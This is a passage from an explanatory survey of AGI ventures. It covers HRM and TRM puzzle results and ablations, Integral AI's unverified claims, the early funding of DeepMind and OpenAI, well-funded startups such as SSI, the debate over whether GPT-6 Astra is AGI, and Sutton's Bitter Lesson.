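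HRM's most important limitation is that it solves a puzzle without the worked examples as input. It receives only the new grid and a label for the puzzle, and it must already have learned what to do with that label. It can't attempt an unfamiliar puzzle until someone trains it on the examples, while a person would just look at them. Training on a new puzzle is a form of learning, and the benchmark allows it, but a model that needs it is a long way from the "general-purpose reasoning systems" that Wang and colleagues said HRM could lead to. They told ARC Prize that they had tried giving the network the examples directly, and that this worked well only with larger collections of puzzles.

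### A smaller network does better

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at a Samsung laboratory in Montréal, thought HRM's builders had relied too much on arguments from biology. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single two-layer network and at most 7 million parameters in its best versions. TRM keeps a current answer and a sort of scratchpad. In each round it updates the scratchpad six times and then the answer once. Each pass has three rounds and, as in HRM, there are up to 16 passes.

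TRM beat HRM on all four benchmarks, scoring 87.4 percent on Sudoku-Extreme, 85.3 percent on the mazes, 44.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

Much of the improvement on Sudoku came from fixing HRM's training. To save memory, HRM learns from only the last two of the six updates in each pass. The mathematical justification for this assumes that the states have stopped changing by then, and Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that they probably haven't after so few updates. TRM learns from the whole of its last round. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put HRM's shortcut back, TRM's Sudoku score dropped from 87.4 to 56.5 percent, almost the same as HRM's. Hierarchy was also slightly harmful, at least on this test. Using two networks instead of one lowered TRM's score from 87.4 to 82.4 percent, and splitting the scratchpad into several levels lowered it to 77.6.

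Larger networks also did worse, probably because 1,000 puzzles are too few to train them. The version of TRM that was best at Sudoku scored zero on the mazes, so even this very simple design needed changes for different types of puzzle. Training for ARC-AGI took four high-end chips about three days, which costs less than $600 at $2 per chip per hour.

Later research mostly supports this view of the loop. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five kinds of network on grid puzzles. HRM and two simpler looped transformers steadily corrected their mistakes over 16 steps, while the other two networks still had more than 30 wrong cells at the end. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also credits repetition more than hierarchy.

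These small networks are now far behind on ARC-AGI. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI donate open-source projects*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2025) reported ARC-AGI-2 scores of 37.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 percent for a system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also using repeated refinement. By mid-2026, according to *ARC-AGI and Small Models*, the best language models scored 70 to 80 percent, while small networks were still in single digits. HRM and TRM remain interesting for how little they cost, but their lead over some 2025 language models did not last.

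### From puzzles to language

In May 2026 Sapient released a language model based on HRM. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *HRM-Text* that it has 1 billion parameters and cost about $1,472 to train, on 16 chips for 46 hours. It scored 60.7 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 84.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These scores are competitive with those of open models two to seven times its size, which took at least 96 times as much computation to train. Those models are still very small compared with frontier models. Sapient says its model is unfinished and not ready to act as a chat assistant.

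This time Sapient ran its own ablations. Its training method used only questions paired with answers, graded the model only on the answers, and let it read each question as a whole instead of word by word. With the same amount of computation, an ordinary transformer scored 48.4 percent on GSM8K with standard training and 75.1 percent with Sapient's method. Replacing the transformer with HRM raised the score to 84.5 percent, so about three-quarters of the total improvement came from the training method and one-quarter from the architecture.

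These experiments are still the best evidence that the two-speed design is useful. On DROP, a reading test, HRM scored 82.2 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for a simpler looped transformer with the same number of parameters and the same computation. A billion-parameter TRM was unstable in training. A smaller TRM was stable but scored lower than the full-sized HRM. Because it also had fewer parameters, that comparison does not isolate the effect of the hierarchy. The hierarchy may add little to a puzzle solver and rather more to a language model.

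The low price is a little misleading because other AI models wrote some of the answers in the training text, and the $1,472 doesn't include the cost of those models. The model was also trained entirely on questions and answers, which suits it to tests in the same format. Wang and colleagues checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data and found a possible effect only on DROP, where the score on questions that hadn't leaked was still 81.1 percent. They conclude that small laboratories and "even individuals" can now afford to train language models from scratch, but they haven't yet shown that the savings continue for larger models.

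### Integral AI's announcement

Jad Tarifi and Nima Asgharbeygi, who had both worked at Google, founded Integral AI in 2021. On December 8, 2025, the company announced that it had successfully tested a model whose layers mirror those of the neocortex. It said robots using the model had learned new skills in the real world without supervision.

Integral defined AGI by three requirements. The system must teach itself entirely new skills in unfamiliar domains, without existing data or human help. It must do so without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects. And it must use no more energy to learn a skill than a person would.

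Integral deserves credit for giving a definition, and its energy requirement is unusually concrete. Someone who spends 20 hours learning to solder uses about 2 kilowatt-hours, if we count the whole body at 100 watts. A single high-end AI chip running at 700 watts would use that much in under three hours. But the announcement leaves open whether the count includes the energy for training the model beforehand, or for the person's childhood, which matters a great deal. The safety requirement is harder to test. If a robot learned 300 skills without an accident, we could be fairly confident only that learning a skill would cause an accident fewer than about 1 in 100 times. The definition also doesn't specify how many skills the system must learn or how difficult they must be, so a machine that taught itself a few simple tasks might qualify.

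Integral did not publish any measurements against these requirements. Its press release has no scores, no energy figures and no link to a paper or code. It offered an "interactive sandbox", and RoboHorizon's *Integral AI Claims AGI Breakthrough With 'World Model'* (2025) describes a few demonstrations, the first in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Sokoban requires planning, but a demonstration in one game is weak evidence that a system can learn any task. Integral also called the model both "AGI-capable" and "still in its infancy", so it may be claiming only that the model could become an AGI one day, which no present test could refute.

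The most enthusiastic response came from Nikola Danaylov, who interviewed Tarifi for a podcast. In *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, Danaylov (2025) called it a "credible claim" that AGI, or at least its foundation, might have arrived. He says the system plans, acts, creates its own training data, consolidates its memories by "dreaming", and keeps updating its weights without catastrophic forgetting. If it does avoid catastrophic forgetting, Integral has solved a problem that Keen and Oak Lab are still working on, and it could show this fairly easily. Carmack's proposed benchmark of eight Atari games, played in rotation, would be a reasonable first test.

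AI researchers seem to have mostly ignored the announcement. *Tokyo Startup Claims It Built A Brain Inspired AGI That Teaches Itself* reports that outside experts were "extremely skeptical", but no named researcher appears to have responded in detail, which is understandable because they had no system to run.

In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Researcher Seeks to Transform Japan's Robots With AI* described Integral as a 15-person company selling AI for industrial robots. It had worked since 2021 with Denso, a maker of car parts, and was in early talks with Toyota, Sony, Honda and Nissan. With Denso, it helps robots learn by watching demonstrations. This could be a good business, but demonstrations are a form of human help, which Integral's definition of AGI rules out. SentiSense's *Former Google AI Researcher Spins off AI Robotics Startup in Tokyo* reported that the company had raised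 about $5.5 million, was seeking another $10 million, and planned to release its model, Genesis, to the public later in 2026. As of early December, it does not seem to have done so.

### How to check a claim like this

Outsiders could check Sapient's claim mainly because the company released its code, which let ARC Prize swap out parts of HRM and Jolicoeur-Martineau rebuild it. ARC Prize's two official test runs cost about $350 in total, so expense probably doesn't explain why most small ventures have had no outside checks.

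A company may have good reasons to keep its code secret, but outsiders can still test its system on tasks it hasn't seen. ARC Prize uses puzzles it keeps offline to score commercial models without seeing their code. Integral could invite a few roboticists to choose ten skills without telling its engineers in advance, count how many the robot learns, and measure how much electricity it uses. The testers would need to choose the skills themselves, because a company that picks its own demonstrations can leave out the failures.

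A good score on a hidden test doesn't show which part of a system produced it, though. From the 32 percent alone, people might reasonably have concluded that Sapient's brain-inspired hierarchy worked, and spent years building on the wrong part of HRM. Only the ablations showed otherwise. Ablations are most useful when someone other than the inventor chooses them, since inventors tend to test the parts they find interesting. They also usually require the code, or at least the inventor's cooperation.

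None of this shows whether a system is an AGI without a definition of AGI, and large companies can be vague about that too. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether the model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Integral had a definition but no published results, while Sapient had published puzzle scores, which can't establish general intelligence on any of the usual definitions.

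Sapient's newest claim is harder to check than its first. In August 2026 Sapient Intelligence (2026) launched PRAXIST, a system that runs its own research experiments, and made it the company's flagship product. Sapient says that PRAXIST reached gold-medal level in 49 of 75 machine-learning competitions for about $3,000, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did so in 34 for about $38,000. The competitions come from a public benchmark, so a customer with access could repeat the test. But the figures are from "controlled internal evaluations", and Sapient did not say which AI models PRAXIST runs on or whether HRM is one of them. Sapient now has a product to sell and more than 50 staff, a large number by the standards of the 2020 survey.

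## DeepMind, OpenAI and the heavily funded startups

Two of the four large projects in the 2020 survey began as small independent ventures with AGI as their stated goal. DeepMind sold itself to Google a little over three years after its founding. OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit, added a for-profit arm at about the same age. Both needed more computing power than they could otherwise afford. Since 2024, a few well-known researchers have raised enough money for computing on that scale almost as soon as they founded their startups.

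### DeepMind before Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in September 2010. *Timeline of DeepMind* describes Hassabis as a former chess prodigy with a computer science degree from Cambridge and a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Legg was a machine-learning researcher from New Zealand who already knew several builders of small AGI projects. In 2001 some of them were planning the book that Goertzel and Pennachin later edited, but could not agree on a title. They rejected "Real AI", and nobody much liked "Synthetic Intelligence". Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI* (2026) recounts that Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" by email. Voss and Pei Wang took part in the discussion. A few years later the physicist Mark Gubrud pointed out online that he had used the phrase in a 1997 paper, which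 hardly anyone had noticed.

DeepMind's first budget did not distinguish it from dozens of other ventures. *DeepMind and Google* reports that the company raised £2 million, of which the investor Peter Thiel contributed £1.4 million. The total was about $3 million, slightly less than Akin had received by 2024.

Thiel had told a conference in 2009 that his biggest worry about the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would transform the world, was that it would take too long. Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became an adviser to the company. Tallinn wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund had joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

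The founders wanted a program that could learn to do almost anything, and they trained it on games. A game has a clear score, and a program can easily replay it thousands of times. A varied set of games also helps show whether a learning method is general, because a trick that works only for Pong will fail at the others.

The program that made DeepMind well known combined reinforcement learning with a deep neural network. It received the screen image and score of an Atari game, but not the rules. Much like Keen's robot, it learned by estimating the points that would follow each move and training on stored records of past play.

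DeepMind published its program's results on seven games in December 2013. AI Magazine (2021) reports that the program could surpass people at Pong, Breakout and Enduro. By 2015 the researchers had extended the test to 49 games, and the program roughly matched or beat a professional player at 29 of them, according to *House · Google DeepMind*.

The learning method was general, but the researchers trained a new network for each of the 49 games, so no single program could play them all. This was still much better evidence than most independent ventures have produced, because the method was the same for every game and the scores were easy to compare with a person's.

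Google announced in January 2014, a month after the first Atari paper, that it was buying DeepMind. Facebook had reportedly tried to buy the company and failed. Reports of Google's price ranged from $400 million to $650 million. *DeepMind and Google* gives $600 million and puts the early investors' return at 5,000 percent. At that rate, Thiel's £1.4 million would have become about £71 million.

Hassabis kept up his pace after the sale to Google. DeepMind's method needed a great deal of computing power to get beyond Atari games, and Google had far more of it than a startup could buy. The founders also obtained two unusual conditions. According to *House · Google DeepMind*, the company would stay in London as a separate organisation, and Google would set up an ethics board to oversee how people used the technology.

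Such conditions depend heavily on the buyer's goodwill, because an acquired company has little power to enforce them. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI groups, Google Brain. But Google kept funding research into general AI, so DeepMind fared much better than Maluuba had under Microsoft.

### OpenAI's missing billion

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who had just left the payments company Stripe. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says the nonprofit structure was Altman's idea.

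Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Coinspeaker's *OpenAI Responds to Elon Musk Lawsuit, Intends to Dismiss All Claims* quotes an email in which Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He suggested $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other people didn't provide. OpenAI then announced that its backers had committed $1 billion, and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

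Most of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI never arrived. OpenAI (2024) put the nonprofit's total at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. TechStory reports that tax filings show a similar total, $133.2 million in donations through 2021, or about 13 percent of the pledge, with nothing from YC Research, one of the named backers. Musk wrote in 2023 that he had given $100 million, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that when he later took OpenAI to court, its lawyer pressed him on the gap between his promises and his payments.

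OpenAI was well funded by the standards of independent ventures. It received more than six times as much in donations as Keen raised from investors, but its founders concluded that donations would not be enough.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces several pages of Brockman's private notes from November 2017, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the case. According to the notes, OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and Brockman wrote that more money would not yet speed up the work. He hoped that two forthcoming demonstrations, a robot hand and a team of programs playing a five-against-five video game, would make people more willing to give. In the longer run the founders expected to need $10 billion. Musk told them that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that figure. He also said he had never expected to supply 70 percent of the cash.

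By then Musk had suspended his quarterly donations. Altman testified that this left OpenAI running "on a shoestring", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The nonprofit tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got slightly less than $50 million. The donors included Good Ventures, which had also backed Vicarious, and Alameda Research, a trading firm run by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

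The founders considered several ways to fund OpenAI. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a for-profit company that he controlled, and when the other founders refused, he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. They refused that too. In January 2018 the founders discussed selling a digital token to raise $10 billion, a month after SingularityNET raised $36 million the same way, but they soon lost interest. Musk resigned in February. In a December email quoted by Fortune (2024), he told them, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Even $2 billion a year would have been 40 times what OpenAI raised in 2018.

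OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" arm within the nonprofit in March 2019, according to its own timeline. Investors could make a profit, but only up to a limit. OpenAI has since turned this arm into a public benefit corporation. In January 2026, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion, roughly a thousand times what the nonprofit had received in donations.

OpenAI chose which of Brockman's notes to publish, and did so to answer Musk's claim that his co-founders had moved towards making money behind his back. Some of the notes support Musk's case. Brockman wrote that converting the organisation without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that Brockman was worried about making Musk a promise and then breaking it, and that the founders never made the promise. The trial did not settle this dispute, because in May 2026 the jury found after two hours that Musk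 had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict.

The two sides disagree much less about the cost. By the end of 2018, both Musk and the founders who stayed thought that building AGI would take billions of dollars. But they were estimating the cost of their own approach, which relied on large neural networks and a lot of computing power. If Voss or Carmack is right that AGI needs only a few good ideas and modest hardware, OpenAI's estimate doesn't apply to them. So far, though, the expensive approach has worked much better.

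### Small teams with very large budgets

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which intends to build a safe superintelligence without releasing products first. According to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, Sutskever thinks enlarging today's models is bringing diminishing returns. He sees their basic weakness as poor generalisation, since a model can excel at one task and fail when the setting changes. He is looking for a learning method closer to the brain's.

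Hawkins, George and Carmack have said similar things, but none of them had Sutskever's budget. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in SSI, about 20 times what Vicarious raised in total. 余 puts SSI's value at about $32 billion. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reports that the company had raised $7 billion by late August. SSI says Nvidia's money will let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). A new way of learning might still need an enormous computer, so Sutskever's doubts about scaling don't contradict his wish for more chips.

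Outsiders have had almost nothing by which to judge SSI. In August, Chen (2026) observed in *Nvidia’s $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever* that SSI had gone two years without publishing a model or selling a product, although one investor expected its first model that month. Nvidia did see some of the research, according to *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (Evertiq, 2026). An investment by a company with that access is better evidence than a public demonstration would be. But Nvidia had another reason to invest. SSI had mostly used Google's chips and will use Nvidia's under the deal, so some of the $5 billion will probably return to Nvidia as sales.

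Mirendil, a San Francisco startup, wants to build AI that can build more capable versions of itself. Two of its co-founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic in January 2026. They think researchers in fields such as chemistry or drug discovery should not have to depend on a few large labs for the best AI, so they plan to make their system widely available. *Don't Be Afraid of Self-Improving AI, Says a16z-Backed Startup Mirendil* (Wright, 2026) describes a technical staff of about 20 and a valuation of $1 billion, but mentions no results. The company had raised $200 million from Nvidia and the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins.

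Mirendil advertises starting salaries of up to $500,000. If all 20 researchers earned that much, their pay would come to $10 million a year, and the first round of funding would cover their pay for 20 years. Most of the money will probably go on computing instead.

AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, and Recursive Superintelligence are also small only in headcount, and each has hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Fitzgerald and colleagues would have put Mirendil in their medium class with NNAISENSE, although Mirendil's first round alone was ten times what Keen has raised. Headcount is an even worse guide to what a project can build now that AI systems write much of the code. The founders of SSI and Mirendil also learned to train very large models at frontier labs, experience that hardly anyone on the 2020 list had. Their companies are more like departments that have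 left a frontier lab than like Susaro or Aigo. Oak Lab, which hasn't disclosed how much it raised, could belong to either group.

### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It had trained the model on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, its largest training run so far. Brockman said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, and he closed his briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios.

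Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and wrote that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot (2026) reports that he had already announced this once in 2026, when AI agents such as OpenClaw impressed him. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, and Huang clearly did. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and that the chips in Texas were Nvidia's. The day Huang posted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

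OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once contained terms that depended on reaching AGI, which gave the word legal consequences. Huxiu reports that fixed dates have replaced those terms. Brockman told reporters that AGI had become more of a spiritual concept for the company, which makes it easier for OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI and harder for anyone to check the claim.

The AGI Society, which Goertzel chairs, grew out of the community that built many of the small ventures. A week after Astra's release, it published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), an attempt to check such claims. The paper found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. It therefore compared Astra's results with the tests proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950. In Steve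 Wozniak's test, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. In Nils Nilsson's employment test, machines have to do the jobs people are paid to do. Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

The AGI Society found strong evidence that Astra had some of the abilities people associate with general intelligence. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of a computer. Nobody had tested Astra directly for other proposed abilities. The AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models even for Turing's test of conversation.

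It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the Millennium Prize problems that Goertzel had thought AI might help to solve in 2026. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

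The most relevant result is probably Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the newest of Chollet's benchmarks. The benchmark consists of small interactive games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores, one from the standard test, where Astra kept only the notes it wrote for itself from one request to the next, and one from a test where it also kept its hidden reasoning.

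| Amount of reasoning allowed | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to doubt the higher score, which seems unfair. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, whereas the standard test discards the model's earlier reasoning and leaves it only its notes. With its reasoning kept, Astra did nearly as well at the lowest setting as at the highest, so the standard test seems largely to measure how well the model writes notes. ARC Prize keeps that test because it lets models from different companies compete on equal terms, and expects a future AGI to pass under those conditions too.

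Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and when Astra kept its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more trial and error than people. The result is remarkable for a large neural network, because Chollet had objected that scaling did not help machines pick up new skills from little experience. ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

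Reliability is a bigger problem for the claim than the choice of test. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 can work independently for about 12 hours if a 50 percent success rate is acceptable, but for only about 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80 percent of the time. Few employers would keep a person who failed that often. Huxiu also argues that the disagreement shows AGI has not arrived, because nobody would dispute it if it had. But people who define AGI differently could keep disagreeing whatever a machine can do.

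Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but people also fail at many things Astra does easily, and nobody denies that people are generally intelligent. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts the claim that Astra is AGI and accuses the critics of changing the standard. It says that Marcus helped to write one definition of AGI but instead judged Astra by his ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

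Astra easily qualifies as an AGI in the weaker sense, which requires breadth but not much sophistication. It has a far better claim to the term than Kimera's Nigel had in 2016. If AGI means matching people across a wide range of mental work, Astra is close, and whether it qualifies depends on how much reliability is required. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a person can acquire, and nobody has shown that Astra meets it. The coffee test would be a reasonable place to start.

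## What the ventures have in common and where they differ

The table compares the 16 best-documented ventures, from oldest to newest. A dash means no reliable figure or date is public. Most of the results come from the ventures' own tests, and they measure things too different to support a ranking.

| Venture | Start | Technical bet | Money | Peak staff | Forecast | Best measured result | Position in late 2026 |
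|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycorp | 1984 (company from 1994) | Hand-written knowledge | About $200 million over four decades | About 50 on average | Cyc learns by itself by 1995 | About half of test sentences correctly turned into logic | Apparently still trading |
| Webmind | 1997 | Many kinds of agent | – | 130 | Human-level AI by mid-2002 | 98% accuracy at sorting documents (own figure) | Closed in 2001 |
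| Aigo | 2001 (founder's first AI company) | One neuro-symbolic memory | Over $100 million in product revenue | 12 (recent) | 18 to 24 months, with 50 more people | – | Back on AGI, seeking a partner |
| Novamente, OpenCog, SingularityNET | 2001 onwards | Different processes sharing a memory | $36 million from a token sale | – | AGI from someone by 2027 or 2028 | – | Early version of Hyperon released |
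| Numenta | 2005 | One brain circuit, repeated | Founders and private investors | – | – | About 70 out of 100 on its own anomaly test | Speeds up other people's neural networks |
| DeepMind | 2010 | Neural networks that learn from reward | About $3 million at first | – | – | Roughly matched or beat a professional at 29 of 49 Atari games (2015) | Frontier lab owned by Google |
| Vicarious | 2010 | Brain-like models of shape and cause | $250 million | – | Not before 2028 | 66.6% of reCAPTCHAs, from five examples per character | Split up and sold in 2022 |
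| GoodAI | 2014 | Identical units that learn to learn | Founder's own | – | – | – | Games, AI agents and drones |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Scaling | $133 million in donations, then billions | – | – | 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath | Frontier lab |
| Integral AI | 2021 | Layers modelled on the neocortex | About $5.5 million | 15 | "AGI-capable" already in 2025 | – | Industrial robots |
| Keen Technologies | 2022 | Learning from reward in real time | $20 million | 6 researchers | 60% chance of initial success by 2030 | A robot that improved at six Atari games | Active, minus two researchers |
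| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | A new way of learning | $7 billion | – | – | – | Active |
| Thousand Brains Project | 2025 (as a nonprofit) | One brain circuit, with reference frames | $2.7 million grant | 8 | – | 93% of 77 objects in new orientations | Active |
| Sapient Intelligence | By 2025 | Small networks that repeat their steps | – | Over 50 | – | 32% of hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Sells a research agent |
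| Mirendil | 2026 | AI that builds better AI | $200 million | About 20 | – | – | Active |
| Oak Lab | 2026 | Learning from reward without stored data | – | – | – | – | Active |

The seven ventures from Integral AI downwards are too young to have a settled outcome. Among the other nine, the most common outcome was a move to narrower products. Numenta, Vicarious, GoodAI and Aigo all did this, though Aigo later moved back. Aigo, Cycorp and Goertzel's projects have each kept going for more than 20 years on modest annual budgets. Google bought DeepMind, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought Vicarious. DeepMind and OpenAI grew into large labs, and only Webmind closed.

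Closure is surely more common than one in nine, because small companies that fold quietly leave little evidence. In the 2020 survey, the updates usually just stopped. The count of four pivots also understates how many ventures turned to narrower work, since Webmind, Cycorp, Integral AI and Sapient all sold something narrower without giving up on AGI.

### Computing power and money

A shortage of computing power held some ventures back. Webmind's AI Engine was too slow to build into most products. Goertzel describes a workaround in which the engine exported rules about how words and concepts relate, and lighter programs used them as a kind of clever thesaurus. DeepMind and OpenAI both gave up some of their independence to get more computers.

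But computing power can't be the whole explanation. Cyc's main difficulty was turning English into logic, and a faster computer would not have solved it. Researchers have also achieved clear results on small budgets, such as DeepMind's first Atari program and the Tiny Recursive Model. A method that works should usually produce measurable results on a small problem. Neither Aigo nor the Hyperon developers have published such a result.

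Funding alone doesn't explain much about how the ventures fared either. Cycorp and Vicarious each had at least ten times as much money as Keen has raised, and neither came close to general AI.

### Two companies from 2010

Vicarious and DeepMind make the best comparison in the table. Both started in 2010 with private money and no product, and Elon Musk invested in both. Vicarious had more money at first. It raised $15 million in one round in 2012, about five times DeepMind's initial budget.

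Vicarious and DeepMind differed in how much they built into their programs. Vicarious built in assumptions about contours, surfaces and objects, while DeepMind left its program to learn nearly everything. Vicarious did better in some early comparisons, such as the one with DeepMind's A3C method on altered versions of Breakout. But neural networks kept improving as people gave them more data and computing power, and nobody has shown that Vicarious's methods would have done the same.

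The comparison between DeepMind and Vicarious is imperfect because DeepMind had Google's computers from 2014 and Vicarious did not. Still, Google was buying a method that could use those computers, while Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, was buying what it praised as "a trailblazing robotics company".

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton described this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), before he joined Keen. He argued that throughout 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have won in the long run. Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough comes from people who instead scaled up search or learning.

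Most projects are too short to benefit fully from the falling price of computing. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. During a three-year project it grows less than threefold, so clever use of human knowledge may well be the best way to improve a program. Over 20 years it grows about a thousandfold, and a method that can use all of that power will probably overtake one that can't.

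Sutton gives four examples. In chess, a program that relied on deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features with neural networks.

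Sutton advises building in only the methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered. He warns against building in simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". Monty has three-dimensional space built in, and the Schema Network had objects built in. Cyc departs from his advice even more clearly, since its staff spent decades entering discoveries by hand.

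Sutton's argument does not count against every method the small ventures used, since OpenCog's MOSES and Lenat's EURISKO are both forms of search. But the number of possibilities can grow so fast that a thousand times more computing power extends a search only slightly. The argument applies only to methods that keep improving as computing power grows, and one has to test a method to find out whether it does.

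The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argued that neural networks move the human work instead of removing it. People designed the vision networks of the time to recognise an object anywhere in an image, because learning this from scratch would have taken far more computation. People also collected and labelled the training data. And a network could mistake a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign, because it had no built-in ability to recognise a colour as the same in different light.

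Brooks was right that ingenuity still matters. Sapient's language model owed most of its gain on a mathematics test to a new training method, which people had to invent. But his example of vision is now a poor one, because vision transformers leave out most of the design he mentions and still do very well if they have enough images. Brooks also warned, correctly, that training costs were putting this kind of AI out of reach of individuals and even large university departments. He thought this made the approach unsustainable, but the large companies have sustained it so far. A reader's comment under his post suggests a sensible compromise, building in knowledge that rules out wrong answers but not right ones. The reader adds that it is not at all obvious how to do this.

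Sutton's argument is discouraging for a small venture. It can't afford enough computers to rely on computation, and if it relies on human knowledge instead, someone with more computers will eventually overtake it. Yet Sutton joined Keen in 2023 and co-founded Oak Lab in 2026. This is consistent with his argument, because he thinks today's large models also depend too heavily on human knowledge, in the form of human writing. In the summary of a 2025 talk, Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), he says the AI industry has to a large extent "lost its way". Every part of his design keeps learning, and the system even learns a separate rate of change for each connection.

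The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton also argued in June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but can't make real discoveries, because it can't evaluate its own output. Three months later OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is a real discovery. Sutton could reply that proofs are unusually easy to check, but he would still need to limit his claim to results that are harder to check.

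### Measures, customers and theories

Most of the ventures had no good way to tell whether they were making progress. At Webmind in 2000, the staff became confident that the design was finished partly because they could explain how it accounted for every aspect of the mind covered in any psychology textbook. This tested how well their theory described thinking but didn't test the program itself. Cyc had a similar problem for much longer. In a critical essay, Liu blames secrecy and insularity for the lack of any evidence that Cyc is generally intelligent.

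This also makes AGI ventures hard to fund sensibly. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, explain how investors normally deal with long shots. Suppose a project costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000. On average it loses $10, so nobody should fund it. Now suppose that a preliminary experiment has a 10 percent chance of a good result, and that after a good result the project has a 10 percent chance of success:

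value after a good result = 0.10 × $10,000 − $110 = $890

value of being able to run the experiment = 0.10 × $890 = $89
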